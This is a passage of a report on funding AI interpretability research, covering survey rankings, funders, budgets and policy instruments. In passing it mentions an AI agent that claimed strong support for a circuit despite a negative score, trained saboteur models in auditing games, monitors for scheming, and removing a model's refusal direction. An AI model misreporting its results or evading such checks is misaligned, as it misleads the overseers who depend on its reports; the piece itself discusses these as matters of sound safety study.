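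Respondents rated the importance and tractability of areas within their own expertise from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They excluded 29 areas with too few ratings, leaving 76.

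| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Transparency | 4.13 | 3.63 | 14.95 | 29 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 | 40 |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 | 50 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 55 |
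| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it has learned, and developmental interpretability studies how a model's internals change during training. Outside this group, research on the mechanisms of reasoning ranked 12th. The top-ranked areas were mostly evaluations of dangerous capabilities, forecasts of new capabilities and monitoring of AI agents.

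The respondents seem to have cared more about checking and using interpretability methods than about finding more features and circuits. But each row is based on only six to eight ratings per question, and the experts disagreed sharply about circuits. The published average and variance for the importance of feature and circuit analysis imply that at least two of the seven raters gave it a 5 and at least one gave it a 1. If one rater had given it a 5 instead of a 1, it would have risen from 60th to 49th. The experts agreed much more about validating methods, so that topic's high rank is more reliable.

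Different people rated different areas, so a 4 from a circuits researcher may not mean the same as a 4 from a cybersecurity specialist. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, which O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. They describe the results as directional and one piece of evidence among many. The survey also predates most of the evidence on steering, auditing games and natural language autoencoders.

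By contrast, the people interviewed for an earlier project, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research. This doesn't prove that opinion turned against mechanistic work in the following year, because the two projects asked different people different questions. A person can also find a subject exciting without expecting $10 million to make much difference to it.

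### What the next $10 million would achieve

People who compare research areas often consider their importance, tractability and neglectedness, which is how little others already spend on them. The three combine like this:

good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per 1% more spending) × (percentage increase in spending per extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness. An extra $10 million doubles spending in a field that has $10 million, but adds only 10% in a field that has $100 million. If every doubling raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points, the extra money adds 2 points in the small field and about 0.3 in the large one.

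O'Brien and colleagues' score doesn't include neglectedness, but their tractability question is about additional money, so some respondents may already have given crowded fields lower marks. A funder who multiplied the score by a separate measure of neglectedness could therefore count neglectedness twice.

To choose between two agendas, a funder can estimate what the next $10 million would achieve in each. Suppose success in agenda A would be worth 100 units and the money raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. Success in agenda B would be worth only 30, but the same money adds 2 points:

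A: 100 × 0.005 = 0.5

B: 30 × 0.02 = 0.6

B is the better use of the money, although success in A would be worth more than three times as much. B's advantage is small, and if the money added only 1.5 percentage points to B's chances, B would yield 0.45 and come second. Nobody can estimate such small changes in probability well enough to be confident of the order.

Timelines can also reverse the ranking. Suppose one agenda is slow, and there is a 50% chance that developers will build a dangerous model before it pays off. If B is the slow one, its yield falls to 0.3 and A becomes the better choice. If A is slow, its yield falls to 0.25 and B's lead grows. Complete reverse engineering is usually slower, so people who expect AGI soon have a reason to prefer pragmatic work. People who expect AGI much later may choose differently, especially if they think today's quick methods will stop working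 on new kinds of model.

A funder also has to consider what existing safeguards do. Suppose B would produce a new monitor, but half its value comes from catching cases the current monitor would catch anyway. B is then worth 15 units instead of 30, its yield falls to 0.3, and A ranks first again.

### Why funders spread their money

Now suppose the funder has $20 million, and the second $10 million in either agenda achieves half as much as the first. Putting everything into A yields 0.75 (0.5 + 0.25), putting everything into B yields 0.9 (0.6 + 0.3), and splitting the money equally yields 1.1 (0.5 + 0.6). So even a funder who doesn't mind taking risks may do best by funding several agendas.

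A portfolio can also protect against a mistaken assumption. If three agendas each have a 20% chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

If several research approaches each have a 20% chance of success, but all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 20%. SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all assume that a sparse dictionary of features can capture what a model computes, so they could all fail together if that assumption is wrong. A funder would be better protected against this risk by supporting a mix of dictionary methods, behavioural tests and models trained to be easier to read.

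Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations. Besides the ambitious and pragmatic ones, these are studying how models learn, tracing the causes of their behaviour over time, having models interpret themselves, and automating the research. They also list opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic work, since money and people devoted to it aren't available for other safety research.

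Spreading money across agendas can leave some with too little to make progress. If a project needs $50 million before it produces anything useful, a funder who considers only what the next $10 million would achieve will always reject it. O'Brien and colleagues found several areas that experts considered very important but hard to advance with $10 million over two years, including the mechanisms of reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge. They think these areas probably need larger programmes that last several years. A small foundation would have to join with others or leave such work to governments.

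Funders also need to know what other funders are paying for. Ten foundations could each have a balanced-looking portfolio and still all neglect the same area. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments should find such gaps and publicise them.

### Herding and fashion

Herding happens when people copy each other's choices instead of using their own judgement. Suppose eleven reviewers are choosing between two proposals, and each would pick the better one 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If the other ten copy the first reviewer, the panel is right only 60% of the time, although its unanimous vote looks more convincing. Funders can reduce this risk by collecting scores before reviewers discuss the proposals or see each other's opinions.

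It is hard to tell how much herding there is in AI safety. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers generally doubted that current agendas covered the full range of plausible approaches. They also predicted their community's views on different research directions remarkably well. They may just have been well informed, but people who know what their colleagues think can also easily tell which proposals will look like safe bets.

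The history of SAEs could be an example of fashion. Many teams took them up after the early results. Google DeepMind's team then cut back its own SAE work and announced the change in a post that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists among the company's safety publications. Schmidt Sciences' call later excluded work on SAE training objectives that doesn't test whether they improve monitoring or steering. This may be a sensible response to disappointing evidence. But if other groups drop SAEs only because a leading team did, they are following fashion again.

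Surveys and maps of the field can make the problem worse because they mostly record work that is already visible. Arb Research, which compiled the *Shallow review* with funding from Coefficient Giving, says it tried to include early-stage ideas but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". O'Brien and colleagues likewise started from published papers to choose their areas and find most of their experts. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that the survey had missed. A funder who relied only on these documents would rarely find an idea that has no papers yet.

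Schmidt Sciences requires methods to beat simpler ones, which protects it against favouring a technique because it is fashionable. It also welcomes evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering based on interpretability. But neither policy protects it against favouring a fashionable topic. A competition about lying can't show whether deception is getting too much attention compared with, say, predicting how models generalise.

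Funders could check old predictions to see whether expert ratings deserve much weight in the next round. The survey's tractability ratings are forecasts of what $10 million would achieve in two years, and the survey also asked respondents how to measure progress in each area. Where an area has received roughly that much extra money, funders could compare the forecast with what happened.

### What companies allow outsiders to study

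Outside researchers mostly have to study models whose weights are public, and this affects which questions they ask. Sharkey and colleagues found that the vast majority of mechanistic research had covered three families of model: an older type of image model, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. The examples in Liars' Bench come from four open-weight models, so a lie detector that does well on the benchmark might fail on Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

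Much of the field's best-known work has come from companies, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. They add that others can misuse the results. In 2023, for example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation by claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, a claim Sharkey and colleagues call false.

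Commercial incentives may also leave some questions understudied. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can meet regulatory standards more easily by understating what its model can do. They think companies may therefore invest too little in finding hidden capabilities, although Anthropic and others have done some work on this. In the survey, detecting such capabilities ranked sixth and received more ratings than any other area.

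O'Brien and colleagues want governments to use measures such as tax incentives to encourage companies to let outside researchers study models before release. Without such access, a foundation can pay an academic team to look for deception in an open model, but the team can't check whether its method works on the commercial models that most people use.

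## What money, people and model access the field has

Funders publish a lot about what they give to AI safety, but seldom say how much of it pays for interpretability. Their figures also describe different things. A foundation may announce a programme before choosing any projects, award a three-year grant, or make part of a grant conditional on the recipient hiring enough people. Adding these figures together would overstate what researchers can spend this year.

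### Money from foundations

Schmidt Sciences' pilot programme on deceptive behaviour is the clearest example of money for interpretability alone. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, and promised decisions by summer 2026. The call did not include a total budget. Schmidt Sciences said it might invest much more if the pilot shows meaningful progress, but it has not yet committed to doing so.

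Schmidt Sciences' work on trustworthy AI covers safety in general, not only interpretability. Its 2026 call offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other. Known awards are smaller. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) names 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists Schmidt awards of $500,000 and $92,364 to its faculty. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 to study when language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour. Her project could count as behavioural interpretability, so any funding total depends heavily on how interpretability is defined.

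Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by the head of its AI safety grantmaking, reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The same piece reports that it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical team's 2025 grants at over $150 million. Neither source shows how much went to interpretability.

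Individual grants give some idea of the scale of funding. Good Ventures, a foundation that follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations, lists $743,500 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts at Stanford. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* records $737,000 over two years for Atticus Geiger's group, which also had to produce course materials and run a mentorship programme. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records a larger round of $16.6 million, which supported interpretability among other research directions.

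Groups can grow quickly once a big funder supports them. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* gives the example of Timaeus, which studies how a model's internals develop during training. Timaeus began in August 2023 with $143,000 for a planned six-month project. Later that year it received $455,000 from another fund, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

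Resolution has the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made, usually reported as $160 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that the base grant is only $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, so the whole grant isn't interpretability money just because Timaeus is now part of the organisation.

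Commitments also cover different periods. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both grants count towards Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure, but much of the spending will come later.

Adding recipients' funding totals to funders' totals can count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, so the two foundations' own figures would already include some of that $30 million.

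### Public money

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, whose backers include government bodies in Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. However, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes £27 million as the total funding available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If AISI did not award all of it, the average grant was smaller.

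The project's plans for a second round are also unclear. The announcement of the 60 awards said applications would open in the summer, but the project's site now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

Interpretability is a small part of this programme. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists it among at least eleven priorities, ranging from cryptography to cognitive science. An equal split among eleven would give it about £2.5 million. The three projects AISI highlights concern an AI system designed to be safe from the start, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training. The first also aims to make a model's reasoning easier to inspect.

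In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology have given $20 million to TRAILS, a consortium of four universities. TRAILS's fourth round of seed funding gave just over $515,000 to five projects, on questions such as how people express trust in AI and how to restore it after a failure. The money is for trustworthy AI, but these projects study people and institutions more than the inside of a model. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House called for funding similar to the UK's a week before the British launch in July 2025, though that call did not announce a programme.

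### Investors and company teams

Venture capitalists have invested more in one interpretability company, Goodfire, than any identifiable grant has given an academic group. Goodfire raised $7 million in its seed round and, within a year of its founding, $50 million in its Series A (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Some of the $207 million total has to pay for products and sales rather than research.

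OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire in the summer of 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report that relies on The Information, describes the talks. OpenAI was investigating safety incidents involving its models and hoped Goodfire's technology would help explain them. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic had invested only $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

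AI companies mostly don't disclose their interpretability teams' budgets, and they may never record the computing these teams use as a separate cost. Companies also pay for outside research, though often on other subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, lists grants for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant went to Apollo Research for black-box monitors, which look for signs of scheming without examining a model's internals.

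### A range for 2026

The table estimates a year's funding from the four sources with the most usable figures. The shares and the number of Schmidt projects are assumptions. The low estimate for Coefficient Giving uses its technical grants in 2025, and the high estimate assumes these grants tripled in 2026, roughly in line with its overall commitments. The table converts pounds to dollars at $1.30 per pound.

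| Source | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences pilot | 5 projects at $650,000 over two years: $1.6M | 20 such projects: $6.5M |
| Coefficient Giving | 5% of $150M: $7.5M | 15% of $450M: $67.5M |
| Alignment Project | 5% of £27M over two years: $0.9M | 20% of £27M in one year: $7M |
| Goodfire | $150M spent over three years: $50M | $150M spent over two years: $75M |
| Total | $60M | $156M |

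Without Goodfire, the estimate ranges from about $10 million to $81 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the total at both ends. Knowing what share of its grants goes to interpretability could narrow the range more than counting every small programme.

The total leaves out company teams, ordinary university budgets and many smaller funders. Including company teams could easily make it much larger. If salaries and computing cost $1 million a year per person, every 100 people in these teams would add $100 million a year.

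Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware (2026) published after their first-quarter results. The estimates in the table equal between 45 minutes and two hours of that spending, at about $83 million an hour. Even if the true figure were ten times the high estimate, it would be about 0.2% of the planned total. Cost alone therefore wouldn't stop these companies from giving researchers much more computing. The comparison doesn't show how much interpretability should receive, since most of the capital spending pays for data centres that serve every kind of product.

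### Why money doesn't quickly become research

Coefficient Giving says its staff's time is the main limit on its impact, and thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has tried to make grants faster by requiring fewer approvals. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's much larger grant took six weeks.

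The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60 of those. Many people want to do this work, but far fewer have proposals that reviewers consider good enough. Some of the other applicants may lack an experienced researcher to help them choose a problem and notice when a result is wrong.

Funders can't create mentors quickly. Suppose a field has 50 mentors, each takes on four newcomers a year, and one newcomer in eight is ready to mentor others after three years. This year's 200 newcomers would add 25 mentors in three years. If funders paid for 400 newcomers instead, each mentor would have to supervise eight, or half the newcomers would have to go without a mentor. AISI offers grantees an expert researcher from its alignment team, which helps but takes up that researcher's time.

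New organisations often recruit from the same small group of people. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at AISI when it launched the Alignment Project, and he now leads Resolution, which has absorbed Timaeus. These moves may make everyone involved more productive, but they don't increase the number of researchers in the field.

Pay makes it harder to keep people in independent research. Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits normally offer, but doesn't expect to match the company shares that leading AI developers give their staff. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. This may keep good people in independent research, though part of any increase in funding will then go towards paying existing researchers more. AISI has still recruited over 100 technical staff across all its work, including senior people from OpenAI and Google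 DeepMind.

### Computing and access to models

Computing costs depend heavily on the method. Training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 H100 hours, which would cost about $11,500 at an assumed $3 an hour, an amount a university group can afford. But transcoders grow much faster than the models they imitate. If cost rises in proportion to the transcoder's size, training one for a model four times as deep and four times as wide, with about 64 times as many parameters, would cost around $2.6 million. Probes and steering vectors cost far less, since researchers mainly have to run the model and record its activations.

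Schmidt Sciences lets applicants choose between money for computing and time on its own machines. It also offers help from software engineers and credits for using commercial models. Such credits usually cover prompts and answers, so they support behavioural research, but they don't let a researcher train a probe on a model's activations if the developer keeps those private.

A few outside organisations are now getting past that barrier. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced Embedded Assessments with Goodfire, Apollo Research, and two groups that evaluate AI systems, METR and Transluce. IT之家 reports that, depending on the project, outside assessors can see model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Goodfire is sending researchers to work inside OpenAI and look for unexpected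 behaviour as models train.

This is much deeper access than a university gets from an ordinary commercial account, but the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire plans to publish only some of its results over time. Goodfire also wants to sell its technology to AI developers, so other researchers have reason to ask for evidence they can check themselves.

### What a five-person university group costs

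The budget below is for a group of one professor, one postdoctoral researcher, two doctoral students and one research engineer at an American university. The salaries and prices are planning assumptions, not published rates. The 10% for overheads (buildings and administration) is the most that Schmidt Sciences allows.

| Item | Assumption | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | Two months' pay and benefits | $50,000 |
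| Postdoctoral researcher | Full-time, with benefits | $100,000 |
| Two doctoral students | Stipend, tuition and insurance at $80,000 each | $160,000 |
| Research engineer | Full-time, with benefits | $180,000 |
| Computing | 20,000 H100 hours at $3 | $60,000 |
| Commercial models and storage | Fixed allowance | $20,000 |
| Travel and other research costs | Fixed allowance | $20,000 |
| Overheads | 10% of the items above | $59,000 |
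| Total | | $649,000 |

People account for about three-quarters of the total. The computing budget would cover roughly five transcoder runs like the one for Gemma 2 9B, or a large number of probe experiments. If the university charged 50% for overheads instead of 10%, the same group would cost $885,000, so a funder's rules on overheads can affect the total more than the whole computing budget does.

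On this budget, the largest Schmidt pilot grant would fund the group for about a year and a half, and the smallest for less than six months. An average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 would last about eleven months. Geiger's group received about $368,500 a year, a little over half of this budget. Most grants of this size therefore support part of a group, and the professor has to combine several or keep the group smaller.

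The engineer's salary is the least certain item. If the group had to offer $400,000 to keep an engineer with an offer from an AI company, the total would rise 37% to $891,000. The group would still have five people and the same amount of computing.

### When AI systems do part of the work

AI agents already do some of the field's routine work, as in Anthropic's auditing games and Nick Cammarata's attempt to label neurons. Resolution wants to extend this to theory, where it believes the most capable models can now make real progress. Its plans for "semiautomated" research include spending on both the models' reasoning and the chips for small and medium-sized experiments. So far it has offered reasons to try this rather than results.

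Agents are cheap to rerun, so the time people spend checking their work becomes more important. Suppose agents produce 100 possible findings at $50 each, and ten are right. If a researcher who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to check each finding, the agents cost $5,000 and the checking costs $20,000, or $2,500 in total for each correct finding. Halving the price of the agents would lower that figure by 10%, while halving the checking time would lower it by 40%. If better agents got 20 of the 100 findings right, each correct finding would cost $1,250.

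Some of the checking can be automated. MechEvalAgent, the checker described earlier, caught an agent that had claimed strong support for a circuit with a negative score. But people are still needed. In Anthropic's test with trained saboteurs, two of the three were found only when a person reviewed the automated results.

A group that replaced one of its doctoral students with agents would also struggle to check the agents' work. The $80,000 it saved would buy 1,600 agent runs at $50 each. At two hours per run, checking them would take 3,200 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, and the group would have one person fewer to do it. It would do better to buy fewer runs and spend some of the money on an engineer who can build reliable automatic checks. It would also need to keep training students, because today's students could supervise newcomers and agents in a few years.

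## Who should pay for more interpretability research, and how

Most known funding for interpretability comes from a few foundations, AI companies and investors. People who want governments and more foundations to contribute argue that the results benefit everyone but companies capture only part of that benefit, that outsiders have to check companies' claims, and that there isn't much time.

### The argument for outside money

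Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. A published research method comes close. Suppose a new way to detect deception costs $10 million to develop. It would be worth $6 million to the company that develops it, $4 million to each of three rivals and $10 million to the public. The total benefit is

6 + 3 × 4 + 10 = $28 million

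but no company would spend $10 million to gain $6 million. A grant of $5 million would change the developer's mind.

Companies benefit from each other's published work. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* builds on a method that Anthropic paid to develop. Anthropic has also released the code for its J++ lens, along with finished lenses and an interactive demonstration.

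Companies also have reasons to keep good results to themselves. Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. If the method in the example were worth $12 million to the company developing it, that company would pay for it without a grant but might not share it. Outside funders can therefore do the most good by paying for work that no company could profit from and for open versions of work that companies keep secret.

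A footnote in Amodei's essay gives some support to the argument about independent checks. He wants developers to treat interpretability like a hidden test set and avoid training a model directly on what the tools show, because the tools would then stop being an independent check. An outside team can go further and keep its tools from the developer.

Independence depends on more than who pays, though. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's safety case on behalf of the evaluation group METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. For a later METR study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, the company provided sensitive data and interviews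 with staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic then redacted a lot of the result, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. A bigger grant would not have given the first review more evidence or prevented the redactions in the second.

### How much time there is

Amodei's forecasts suggest that powerful AI could arrive before interpretability can reliably diagnose it. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035.

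He also announced a nearer goal for Anthropic, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of December 2026, published results are still far from this. Agents without access to training data won Anthropic's auditing game at most 15% of the time. Lindsey's team has since turned to shorter-term work, which may catch some problems sooner but isn't evidence that the goal is within reach. Nobody could say for certain whether Anthropic had met the goal, because Amodei didn't specify which problems count or how often a tool must find them.

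Meanwhile, AI development has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a dangerous level of capability was four years away at the old rate, it would be about 2.1 years away at 1.9 times that rate, or between 1.4 and 2.7 years across METR's interval. A three-year grant awarded today would end after models had reached that level. This assumes that the faster pace continues and that benchmark scores track the danger. AI assistance could also speed up interpretability research. Anthropic has begun to delay its own development by six weeks and will review the arrangement in January.

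Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL make a related argument in a 2026 paper. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes two trends that worry them. When AI systems design and refine other AI systems, people may see better results without knowing what produced them. When AI agents communicate mainly with each other, their language may drift until people can't follow it. Horvitz and West think AI systems that help build other systems should produce explanations people can examine. They also warn that people may lose interest in understanding AI.

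This warning about where AI is heading points to work that companies are likely to neglect, though it doesn't settle who should pay for research. If agents from several companies communicate, no single company has much reason to pay for a study of the whole network. Mace AI (2026), a company that sells tests of AI agents, raises a similar question about how to measure harm when several agents contribute to it. It is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia for one academic year, partly so that people outside the company can inspect the methods.

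### The companies can afford it

AI companies could pay instead. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The extra £120 million (about $160 million) that Britain promised its AI Security Institute in October 2026 is around 1.3% of those expenses. Anthropic has already moved dozens of employees to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also mentions a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

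This is a good argument about who should pay, but a company that pays for research directly also chooses the projects and can end them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time and calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The objection therefore supports making companies pay into a fund that someone else controls. Until such a fund exists, there won't be much independent work unless governments and foundations pay for it.

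A related objection is that companies will do the research anyway because it helps them sell products. Fortune (2026) observes that many of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe have also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses value. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where lenders can't use opaque models because the law requires them to explain their decisions. The public gains little if its money pays for work that companies would have done themselves.

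The objection holds for tools that find and fix ordinary faults. It is much weaker for replications, measurements of how many flaws a tool misses, and evidence that a product is unsafe, because a company may lose money by publishing these. A funder could ask every applicant why no company would pay for the project, and reject those without a good answer.

### The research could make AI more dangerous

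Findings about how models work can help people build more capable ones, as work on induction heads did for state-space models. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that details of what is speeding up its research could show others how to speed up theirs. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. For example, someone who finds the direction that makes an open model refuse requests can remove it.

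Interpretability probably contributes little to the current acceleration. METR attributes most of the recent speedup at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, which would continue if every outside interpretability grant ended. The risk also varies by project. A study of how many flaws an auditor misses does little to help a developer build a stronger model, but a study of which internal structures make training more efficient could help a lot. The objection justifies reviewing projects of the second type before publication, or not funding them, but it is a poor reason to withhold money from audits and replications.

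### Fast growth and false confidence

The field has already been through one boom. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after early success with sparse autoencoders in 2023. Disappointment followed within two years, and another boom could end the same way on a larger scale.

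Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that this part of the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff. A new fund of $60 million a year could pay for about 92 of the five-person university groups costed earlier, or some 460 people. Even if most of them worked on other kinds of interpretability, there would not be enough experienced researchers to supervise them. Some of the money from the first boom paid for the tests that exposed the problems, which is the usual reply to this objection, but many teams had committed to the method before those tests existed. The objection is still a reason to limit how fast funding grows, and to pay for tests, engineers and shared tools before new research groups.

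More research could also do harm if people trust its results too much. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds 30% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95) ≈ 3.6%

Suppose the developer also has a safeguard that would prevent half of the resulting failures. With the safeguard and no audit, the chance of a failure is 2.5%. If the developer drops the safeguard because the audit was clean, the chance rises to 3.6%, so the public is worse off even though the audit made the model look safer.

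Horvitz and West argue that even partial understanding can be useful, especially if it catches risks early. In the example, it does help if the developer keeps the safeguard, because the chance of failure then falls to about 1.8%. The danger of false confidence therefore depends on what people do with a result. Funders can ask for published miss rates, and regulators can refuse to accept a clean internal audit as a substitute for other protections.

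### Ways to pay

Money is only one of the field's shortages, and each funding instrument helps with a different one.

| Instrument | Constraint it relieves | What it needs first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants | Money for a particular study | Reviewers who can judge the work | Staff leave when the grant ends, and nobody maintains their tools |
| Long-term centres | Too few mentors and engineers | Experienced leaders and a host institution | The centre keeps a failing agenda alive |
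| Shared computing and models | The cost of studying large models | Open weights and support staff | The models become outdated |
| Prizes and blinded competitions | A lack of fair comparisons between methods | Test cases with known answers | Teams learn the quirks of the test, or can't afford to enter |
| Structured access to company models | No view inside commercial models | Security rules and a right to publish | Companies choose lenient reviewers or redact the findings |
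| Levies | Companies that benefit without paying | A law and an independent body to spend the money | Governments divert the money |
| Spending or reporting duties | Too little company research, or too little information about it | Clear definitions | Companies relabel other work or file vague reports |

Centres suit work that lasts longer than a doctorate, but they tie up a lot of money. In June 2026 UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, put £60 million into two university AI labs. The labs work on open-source AI and on training without large data centres, so they are useful here only as a guide to what a centre costs. The £30 million (about $40 million) for one lab would pay for six five-person interpretability groups for ten years. Before committing that much, a funder should either be fairly sure of the centre's agenda or give its leaders freedom to change direction.

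Companies can also contribute in kind. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give model credits to a new public laboratory in Britain. According to CNA, the credits are worth up to £200 million. Similar credits for interpretability would mainly help researchers who study model behaviour.

A blinded competition, like the one Schmidt Sciences runs for academics and non-profits, costs less than a centre and is harder to win with a persuasive story. Prizes paid only at the end would exclude groups that can't cover their own costs, so organisers may also have to offer small grants.

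For structured access, the contract matters more than the budget. The contract could let a company redact trade secrets and security details but not conclusions, and require it to visibly mark each redaction. METR already opens its review by stating what Anthropic was allowed to redact and what it did redact. Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

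A levy deals directly with the public-good problem. In the opening example, the four companies together gain $18 million from a method that costs $10 million. If each pays $2.5 million, the developer comes out $3.5 million ahead and each rival $1.5 million ahead, without any taxpayers' money. Even a levy of 0.5% on $12 billion of operating expenses would raise $60 million a year, about the same as the low estimate given earlier for the field's identifiable funding in 2026. But a levy on expenses would also tax what companies spend on safety, so a legislature might prefer to base it on revenue or on the computing used to train models.

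Amodei opposes laws that would require companies to examine their models' internals, at least for now, because it isn't clear what such a law should require. He would accept a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability before a release. He runs one of the companies that would have to comply, but researchers still disagree about how to verify an explanation, which supports his argument. A duty to report which tools a company used, what the tools missed and what the company changed as a result would be easier to write than a duty to pass an examination of its models' internals. A minimum spending requirement could be the worst option, because companies could meet it by labeling ordinary debugging as interpretability.

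### Two American precedents

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme (XAI) in 2016. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), DARPA wanted revolutionary methods rather than small improvements, including models that were easier to explain but still accurate. It also wanted results that people could understand and trust.

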